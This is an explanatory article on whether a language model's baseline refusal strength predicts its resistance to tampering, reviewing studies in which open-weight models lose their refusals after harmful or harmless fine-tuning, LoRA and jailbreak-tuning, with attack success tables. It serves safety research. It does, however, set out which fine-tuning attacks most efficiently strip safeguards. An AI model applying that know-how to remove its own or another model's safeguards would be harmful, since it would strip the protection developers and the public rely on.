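# Refusal strength and tamper resistance as separate properties of language models

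## Two properties of a safety-trained model

Most developers of large language models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. They test this by sending the model a list of such requests and counting how often it complies. This count measures only how the model behaves before anyone else modifies it. Anyone with a copy of the model can train it further, and a little further training can undo the refusals. A model's *baseline refusal strength* is how reliably it declines harmful requests before any such modification. Its *tamper resistance* is how much effort it takes to restore harmful behaviour by modifying the model while keeping it useful.

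Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skin-Deep* that a model's refusal of a test prompt does not establish that it will still refuse after the model is changed. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls a model whose safeguards are easily removed "fundamentally unsafe", however well it behaves in ordinary use. Whether baseline strength predicts tamper resistance is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires some background and notation.

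### How developers train a model to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but it follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the usual opening stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training minimises

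$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each next token. To teach refusal, developers add harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal. The formula treats "I can't help with that" like any other answer, and somebody who later wants the opposite behaviour can use the same formula with different targets.

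A model can learn to refuse harmful requests even when refusals are a small share of its training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with a fully public training recipe, describes similar proportions of safety data. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, called Think, safety prompts account for about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts in supervised fine-tuning. They account for about 12,000 of 200,000 in the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards good answers to roughly 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate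 category for safety.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these stages with SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. An automated judge marked which final answers gave real harmful assistance. Most of the refusal behaviour came from supervised fine-tuning. The share of harmful answers was 39.0% for the base model. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 8.9% for the Think version and 3.0% for Instruct, the version without long reasoning. By the end of training, it was 7.6% for Think and 3.9% for Instruct.

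Some developers no longer treat refusal as the goal of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to either answer in full or decline, depending on the user's apparent intent. The result was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model answered one technical question but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each answer's helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and used the product as the reward, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way may answer a dubious question in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. A test that only counts refusals would count that answer as a failure, which is one reason to define safety by the harm in the answer.

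### Open weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and have no access to the weights. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies stay in circulation. External safeguards also offer little protection, because users of open models can trivially switch off content filters (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).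 The remaining protection is whatever the developer has built into the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. People often use it for ordinary purposes, such as improving a medical summariser or giving a chatbot a house style. Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of matrices of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than 1% of that. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. People who fine-tune models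 for harmful purposes get the same savings.

### How researchers score refusal

The commonest measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Lower is safer. The name is awkward at baseline, where the "attack" may be nothing more than a plain request, but the arithmetic is the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for $n$ requests and up to $K$ attempts at each as

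$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{judge } J \text{ marks at least one of the } K \text{ answers to request } i \text{ as harmful}\right].$$

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on both subscripts, the number of attempts and the judge. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance, with no change in the model. In one experiment, Llama 2 7B complied with none of 50 plain requests when asked each one once. With 100 attempts per request, the ASR was 50% under a judge that checks for useful harmful content and 100% under one that only searches for stock refusal phrases. The gap was wider for attacks that translate the request into a less common language, which scored 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the stricter judge. Many of the replies just translated the request back into English.

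Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built their scoring method around this problem. (A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals.) A harmful answer requires a model that is both willing and able to give it, and phrase matching checks only the willingness. Their evaluator is a language model with a rubric. It decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($v$) the answer is from 1 to 5, and combines the three:

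$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + v - 2}{8}.$$

The StrongREJECT rubric gives a score of 0 to a refusal or an answer too vague to be useful, and a score of 1 to a detailed and convincing harmful answer. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on this scale, while the rubric overstated it by an average of 0.01.

### Withholding knowledge and lacking it

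A model can fail to give harmful help for two reasons. It may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, in which case a tamperer only needs to stop the refusals. Or it may never have learned the material because its developers kept it out of the pretraining data, in which case a tamperer also has to supply the knowledge. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, distinguish removing information from hiding it, where a model does badly on a test of a subject but its internal representations still contain the answers. Developers cannot tell these cases apart with a simple question-and-answer test.

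Keeping a model ignorant also has a weakness, because the prompt can supply the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. Most of the definitions below apply to both kinds of safeguard, but "refusal strength" strictly applies only to a model that could answer and does not.

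### Tampering, deliberate and accidental

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) in a way that weakens its safeguards. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), tampering includes fine-tuning, steering the activations, pruning weights, storing weights at lower precision and merging one model with another. Research so far has concentrated on fine-tuning.

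*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious tampering, where somebody wants an unrestricted model, from accidental tampering, where somebody adapts a model for a harmless purpose and erodes its safeguards as a side effect. Researchers have reported accidental tampering repeatedly since 2023, but its effects are erratic. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless material such as school mathematics and found that safety generally got worse over the first two passes through the data and then improved. Only one of the four models became more harmful on average.

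### The two properties defined

Let $H(M, a, c)$ be the harmfulness of model $M$ after tampering of type $a$ and amount $c$. Harmfulness can be an ASR or an average StrongREJECT score. One type of tampering is LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples. The amount can be measured in training steps, examples, computing time or money.

$H(M, a, 0)$ measures baseline refusal strength, with lower values meaning stronger refusal. At zero cost nothing has happened yet, so the value doesn't depend on $a$ and can be written $H_0(M)$.

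Tamper resistance concerns how $H$ rises with $c$. One can fix a budget and read off how harmful the model has become, or fix a harmfulness threshold $\varphi$ and read off how much it cost to get there. The second reading gives the recovery cost:

$$C_\varphi(M, a) = \min\{\, c : H(M, a, c) \ge \varphi \ \text{ and } \ U(M, a, c) \ge (1 - \delta)\, U_0(M) \,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a measure of general ability, $U_0(M)$ is its value before tampering, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable loss of ability. If no amount of tampering satisfies both conditions, the recovery cost is infinite. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* uses nearly the same scheme, measured in training steps. It defines resistance as *strong* when harmfulness never passes the threshold and *weak* when passing it takes more steps than the attacker can run. Rosati and colleagues' version counts the updates needed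 for the model to fit the attacker's data to a set degree, and takes the minimum over a whole family of attacks. The attacker chooses the method, so a high recovery cost against one attack is only an upper limit on the model's resistance to all of them.

The condition on $U$ is the utility constraint. Without it, attacks that ruin the model would count as successes. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B for harmfulness alone, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model may readily agree to help with a crime but give no useful help. They therefore count only attacks that lower the model's score by at most 10% of its original value. Automated judges can also misgrade broken models. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models replied to harmful requests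 with a single character, and the judge marked many of those replies unsafe.

The resources an attack requires are harder to quantify. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures, and the field has no agreed tests. They note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Step counts are useful for comparing two models under the same attack, but they are a poor guide to whether the work involved would deter an attacker.

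The example below uses invented numbers to show how far the two properties can diverge. Suppose that both models keep their general ability throughout and that their attack success rate (ASR) only rises.

| Invented model | ASR as released | Fine-tuning steps | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 | 80% |
| B | 6% | 500 | 20% |

On a benchmark of the released models, A looks six times as safe as B. But with the threshold at 50%, an attacker needs at most 10 steps to reach it with A and more than 500 with B. Someone deciding which model to publish with open weights would choose the wrong one if they went by the first column of percentages. The choice of threshold also matters. At 5%, an attacker needs zero steps with B because it starts above the threshold, even though it barely changes under attack.

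### Three versions of the prediction question

"Does baseline safety predict tamper resistance?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one answer need not carry over to another.

- **The ranking question.** Take several models and order them by $H_0(M)$. Does the order hold after each has undergone the same attack at the same cost?
- **The cost question.** Does a lower $H_0(M)$ go with a higher recovery cost $C_\varphi(M, a)$?
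- **The training question.** Take one model and give it more refusal training, so that its $H_0$ falls. Does its recovery cost rise?

The ranking can hold even when the models differ too little in how much fine-tuning it takes to remove their safeguards for the difference to matter. If fine-tuning adds 40 percentage points to every model's ASR within ten steps, the safest model at baseline is still the safest afterwards, but all of them have lost their safeguards almost at once. The training question differs from the other two because it is about cause and effect. Released models differ in size, data and training objectives, as Latif and colleagues caution, and any of these could affect both properties. The two properties might therefore correlate across models even if extra refusal training did nothing for resistance, or fail to correlate when such training does help, because other differences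 outweigh its effect.

One link between the two properties is trivial. A model that already complies with harmful requests has no refusal to remove, so it needs no tampering to reach any threshold at or below its baseline. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* accordingly treats resistance as presupposing a model that is already safe. A comparison that mixes compliant models with refusing ones will tend to show a correlation for this reason alone. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64 before any tampering and 0.90 after the worst attack. They attribute the high final score partly to weak initial safety, and not purely to greater susceptibility to tampering. Lee and colleagues deal with the problem by requiring models to be initially safe, which they define as complying with at most 10% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Whether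 refusal strength predicts tamper resistance is only an interesting question for models that pass some such test. The baselines of those models often differ by only a few percentage points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

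## Comparing released models before and after tampering

One way to answer the ranking question is to score models' refusals, attack all the models in the same way and score them again. Hossain and colleagues did this with TamperBench for 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sixteen are ordinary releases from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They form eight pairs, each with a base model and its post-trained version, and range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The other five are copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had retrained to resist attack, and are relevant here only because the totals include them.

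### How TamperBench attacks a model

The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate accidents by fine-tuning the model on harmless text, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. Three fine-tune it directly on harmful examples, one updating all the weights, one using LoRA, and one using examples in a language other than English. Three more are versions of jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful examples also include framing typical of jailbreak prompts, so the model learns to comply with requests framed that way. The last attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt while it answers.

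The damage from fine-tuning depends on the training settings, and one badly chosen setting can make a fragile model look resistant. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials for each model and each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, for a total of 6,720 runs across all models. From each search, they kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that stayed within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro performance. They did not search settings for the attack on internal representations, because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute.

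The search optimized only for harmfulness, and the limit on lost ability was applied afterwards. An attacker who included that limit in the search might do better, so the published scores are best read as a lower bound on what tampering can achieve.

The limit is also noisier for weaker models. Hossain and colleagues measured ability on a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 59% of them right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the limit allows a fall of 5.9 points. For a model that gets 20% right, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the limit allows a fall of only 2. Asking the same questions before and after removes some of this error, but chance still has a larger effect on which attacks count against a weak model. When Hossain and colleagues loosened the limit from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, with the largest jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.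 Part of those two models' apparent resistance at the 10% limit was therefore due to the choice of limit.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonably good proxy for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

### Where the models ended up

At least one of the attacks raised the StrongREJECT score of each of the 21 models above 0.74. The six undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended between 0.86 and 0.90. For comparison, a model that refuses one request in ten and answers the others in specific and convincing detail scores about 0.85. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack.

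The University of Waterloo's press statement, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), describes the set as "21 of the most popular" open models and says the safeguards on all of them could be defeated. The claim about safeguards is a fair summary of the result. The claim about popularity needs some qualification, since five of the 21 are research variants of a single Llama model and none has more than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on models of 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are still smaller than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

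### Why a narrow band leaves little to predict

For the ranking question, how close the models' scores are after tampering matters more than how high they are. Before tampering, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base version scored 0.31. Afterward, both scored between 0.86 and 0.90, so the gap between them shrank from 0.33 to at most 0.04.

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. A correlation measures how far differences in one quantity go along with differences in another, so it needs differences in both. If every model ends at nearly the same score, most of the variation that remains is measurement error, which no baseline can predict. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the models' true scores after the attack and $\sigma_E$ that of the error in measuring them. Then, leaving aside any error in the baseline,

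$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the error is $\sigma_E = 0.02$ and baseline strength predicts the true final scores perfectly. If those scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.4, $\sigma_T$ is about 0.115 and the observed correlation will be about 0.99. If they are spread evenly over a range of 0.04, $\sigma_T$ is about 0.012 and the observed correlation falls to 0.50, even though the underlying relationship is just as strong.

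The choice of harmfulness test makes the models' order more uncertain. Hossain and colleagues compared changes in StrongREJECT with changes on three other safety benchmarks across 48 combinations of model and attack, and found rank correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54. These correlations are high enough to establish that tampering made models more harmful, but models a few hundredths apart on one benchmark could easily swap places on another.

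Suitable models are also scarce. Eight of the sixteen undefended ones are base models, which have not had the usual refusal training. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied too readily from the start to pass an initial safety test like the one Lee and colleagues use. That leaves at most seven models, all from Qwen3 or Llama 3. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so only a very strong relationship could be detected.

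Baseline strength may still be related to resistance under milder attacks. TamperBench gives the attacker a generous budget and records only the worst result, so its scores don't show how quickly each model gave way. A model that lost its refusals almost at once can end with the same score as one that held out for most of the training. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, monitors the model throughout fine-tuning for this reason. The TamperBench results therefore leave open whether stronger baseline refusals make tampering take more effort. For a developer worried about a determined attacker, though, the narrow band shows that a better refusal score at release gave these models almost no protection against the worst attack.

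### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing the two Mistral models may not show whether a model that is safer before tampering is also safer afterwards, because the base model's score of 0.31 seems to come mostly from failing to answer properly rather than from refusing. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from each of several models. Mistral-7B-Base refused one request and produced incoherent text for four. The smallest Llama 3 base model neither refused nor answered any of its ten requests. It continued the user's prompt in nine cases and produced incoherent text in the tenth.

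Base models can also refuse harmful requests. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* describes tests in which base models declined 48% of harmful requests and chat models declined 90%, while both declined only 3% of harmless ones. In the small sample from TamperBench, Qwen3-4B-Base refused four out of ten requests. A base model's low harmfulness score reflects some mix of refusal and inability to do the harmful task, and the mix varies between model families.

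Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version is still useful because the two share an architecture, a size and most of their training data. Among released models, this comparison comes closest to testing whether adding refusal training makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores across the malicious attacks, graded by a small model trained to reproduce the rubric's scores.

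| Family and size | Base, after attack | Post-trained, after attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

At every size, the post-trained Qwen3 model ended up less harmful than its base version, while the post-trained Llama 3 model ended up more harmful than its base version. Hossain and colleagues say only that there may be differences between base and post-trained models. At 8 billion parameters the gap is only 0.03 in either direction, which is too small to support a strong conclusion. But the two families differ consistently enough to rule out a simple rule that post-training always makes a model more resistant or always makes it less resistant.

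The components of the StrongREJECT score help explain the reversal. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base each refused 10% of requests, but the Instruct version's answers were slightly more specific (4.82 against 4.78 out of 5) and slightly more convincing (4.75 against 4.71). Hossain and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made Llama better at answering in general, and that this skill survived the tampering and improved the harmful answers too.

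That explanation fits the 8-billion-parameter models well, but the gap between them is small. Putting the averages into the StrongREJECT formula gives roughly 0.85 for the Instruct model and 0.84 for the base model. The explanation is less complete for the smallest Llama models, where the gap is widest. The Instruct version gave more specific answers than the base version (4.71 against 4.33), but it also refused less often (12% against 20%), which must account for some of the difference.

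In Qwen3, the gap also comes from both refusals and answer quality. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained model refused 15% of requests after the attacks and gave slightly vaguer and less convincing answers than the base model, which refused 9%. By the same rough arithmetic, the extra refusals account for somewhat more than half of the gap. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were almost identical (11% and 10%), and answer quality accounted for roughly two thirds of the small gap.

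A small rewriting of the score makes the pattern easier to see. Let $w$ be the share of harmful requests that a model answers and $q$ the average quality of those answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Then harmfulness before and after tampering is approximately

$$H_{\text{before}} \approx w_0\,q_0, \qquad H_{\text{after}} \approx w_1\,q_1.$$

Baseline refusal strength concerns $w_0$, a model's willingness to answer before the attack. If it predicts anything about safeguards, it should predict $w_1$, the willingness after the attack. But in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models discussed here, $w_1$ lies between 0.80 and 0.91 regardless of $w_0$. Because $w_1$ varies so little, the order of the final StrongREJECT scores depends heavily on $q_1$, which reflects how well each model answers questions, and is therefore fairly close to a ranking by competence.

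This is also why small models can look resistant. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, though they refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%). The smaller model had hardly any more of a safeguard left and scored lower because it wrote worse answers.

### Different attacks, different rankings

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar convergence in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They applied six fine-tuning methods to four safety-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 1,900 unsafe questions. Gemma 2 started with strong safeguards and Mistral with weak ones, but these differences largely vanished once harmful fine-tuning succeeded. The models also became more alike in which categories of harmful request they answered. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning examples, which were the same for all four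 models, determined that pattern.

Gemma 2 had the strongest safeguards at the start and was also the hardest model to tamper with by most methods, as one would expect if baseline strength predicted resistance. It resisted all four methods that train a model to imitate example answers, and only a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers succeeded. Four models are too few to tell this pattern from coincidence. An attacker also needs only one method that works, so Gemma 2's recovery cost is set by the method it failed to resist. A tester who had tried only the other five would have badly overestimated that cost.

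There is some evidence of a more general link between kinds of robustness. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares 5 attacks through prompts and other inputs with 6 tampering attacks. A few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in how well models resisted attack, and success at tampering predicted the success of held-out input attacks. This suggests that tampering tests are informative about jailbreaks, but it is much weaker evidence that a refusal score predicts tamper resistance. The study used tampering results to predict the results of input attacks, not the reverse. Those input attacks were designed to get past a model's safeguards, which makes them a much harsher test than the plain requests that measure baseline refusal. The study was also testing methods for removing harmful capabilities, whereas an ordinary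 release still has those capabilities but refuses harmful requests.

### What varies along with refusal

Even if a much larger set of models, with accurate baselines and a wide range of final scores, showed a clear correlation, it would be hard to interpret because family, size, training data and capability all vary together across released models.

Capability alone could produce a positive or negative correlation between harmfulness before and after tampering. Weak models give poor answers in both cases, so pooling them with strong models would tend to produce a positive correlation even if safeguards had no effect. But developers may put more safety training into their most capable models. Those models would then start with the lowest harmfulness scores and, once tampered with, write the most useful harmful answers. The resulting negative correlation could be mistaken for evidence that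 refusal training makes models easier to corrupt.

These differences are also hard to adjust for afterwards. The sixteen undefended models in TamperBench come from three developers, and models from one developer tend to share data and training methods, so they are far from sixteen independent observations. Meta has described substantial safety training for Llama, but the details for Qwen and Mistral are unknown. A difference between Qwen3 and Llama 3 could come from the amount or kind of refusal training, or from something in the pretraining data with no obvious connection to safety.

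Comparing base models with their post-trained versions removes some of these problems, but post-training changes more than refusal. It also teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and write in a certain style. In Llama 3, post-training improved answering enough to make the post-trained models more harmful than their base models after an attack. To isolate the effect of refusal, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in their refusal training, then tamper with each copy in the same way.

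## Experiments that strengthen refusal and then fine-tune on harmless data

Research on this question began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally made two safety-trained assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, more willing to help with harmful requests. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with example answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. Before and after fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

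| Model | Harmless data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting figures differ slightly because Qi and colleagues tested it with each dataset's own system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation). Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples did far more damage, raising the share to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama.

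Qi and colleagues concluded that even impeccable safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Stronger refusals might still last longer, but they couldn't test this because they used only one version of each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more harmful than Llama both before and after fine-tuning, but the two models were fine-tuned differently. OpenAI controlled how its service fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Qi and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights themselves.

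### Adding refusal training to a finished model

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far of whether extra refusal training raises tamper resistance. The team made two strengthened versions each of the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models. They trained one version on 256 extra safety examples and the other on about 10,000, which paired harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark that grew out of Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions, the released Llama and Qwen models had attack success rates of 6.2% and 7.3%. All four strengthened models scored 0%.

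Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either updating all the weights ("full" in the table) or using LoRA. Each figure is the average of two runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

| Version | ASR before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
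| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama + 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama + 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen + 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen + 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The two strengthened Llama versions both started at 0% on HEx-PHI but were 26 points apart after full fine-tuning on 100 examples. A third Llama model, which Guo and colleagues strengthened with direct preference optimisation, also started at 0% and ended at 67.0%. The HEx-PHI scores from before fine-tuning did not predict these differences.

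One reason is that the benchmark cannot show improvement beyond a score of 0%. A model that gives no harmful answers to 330 requests could still have a true rate of up to about 0.9%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. More importantly, a model that barely refuses gets the same count of harmful answers as one that refuses by a wide margin.

The versions that looked safer at the start also often ended up worse. Guo and colleagues repeated the full fine-tuning on 100 examples with Dolly, which makes five tests for each model family. Across the ten tests, the version with 256 extra examples ended with a higher ASR than the released model nine times, and the version with 10,000 did so three times. In the starkest case, Llama after LoRA on 100 examples, the released model's ASR fell from 6.2% to 2.4%, while that of the version with 256 extra examples rose from 0% to 24.5%. Under a third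 training method, which is designed to limit this kind of damage, the strengthened versions did better than the released models in seven of eight comparisons.

Some of these runs damaged the models too much to count as successful tampering under a utility constraint. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the Llama versions' scores on MMLU, the older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, by 20% to 25% of their starting values. With 5,000 examples, their scores fell to between 28% and 31%, where guessing would give 25%. None of the table's full fine-tuning results for Llama would meet Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit if it were applied to MMLU. But the Qwen versions lost only 4% to 7% with 100 examples, and LoRA lowered every version's score by less than 5%. The gap between the two strengthened Llama versions also appears in runs that meet the limit, and was 28 points after LoRA on 5,000 examples.

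The ranking of the versions also depends on which harmless examples are used for fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used two existing methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflict least with safety training, and fine-tuned the three Llama versions on each selection. With one selection, all three finished between 52% and 55%. With the other, the version with 10,000 extra examples finished worst, at 70.6%, and the version with 256 finished best, at 61.8%. The 26-point gap therefore reflects the choice of fine-tuning data as well as the models.

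Baseline results also depend on the benchmark. Guo and colleagues report that a released model responded safely to 44.8% of StrongREJECT prompts, a far lower rate than on HEx-PHI. The version trained on 10,000 extra examples responded safely to 90.5%, but fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples reduced this to 47.0%, removing almost all the benefit of the extra training.

Refusals were also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase, without further training, cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version with 10,000 extra examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. Guo and colleagues infer that the models still recognise harmful requests and that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns recognition into refusal. A company could use these methods to repair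 a model it had weakened by accident, but they don't protect against someone who removes refusals deliberately, because that person has no reason to apply them.

### Adding safety data to a base model

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite, that more safety data made refusals more durable. They used direct preference optimisation to train four versions of the Llama-2-7B base model on data from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured its attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests.

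| Alignment examples | ASR before | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0% | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0% | 32% |
| 45,000 | 1% | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0% | 15% |

Perin and colleagues give the figure for 22,500 examples as 33%, 47% and 53% in different parts of the paper. The version with the most data does best whichever is correct. If the figure is 53%, durability improves over most of the range, but if it is 33%, the three smaller amounts of data are about equally good and only the largest does better.

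As in Guo and colleagues' experiment, the baseline scores did not predict the final scores. The baseline scores ranged from 0% to 1%, and the final scores from 15% to 53%. The amount of alignment data predicted durability better than the refusal score did.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, ran a similar experiment in which the baselines did differ. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model to follow instructions, with zero to about 7,700 safety examples mixed in. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on Alpaca, on SAMSum (a set of chat conversations with summaries) or on 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from models trained with the full safety dataset and with random subsets of it.

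| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 75.3% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 64.0% |

Among the three versions with safety training, the one that was safest before fine-tuning was always the safest afterwards. The same order held for a model with 13 billion parameters. This is the best evidence in these experiments that more refusal training improves both refusal strength and tamper resistance. But fine-tuning on Alpaca still raised the share of unsafe answers by 29 to 35 percentage points in each safety-trained version, and the version trained on 1,000 safety examples ended up no safer than the one trained on none. After harmful fine-tuning, even the version with the most safety data gave unsafe answers to almost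 two thirds of requests.

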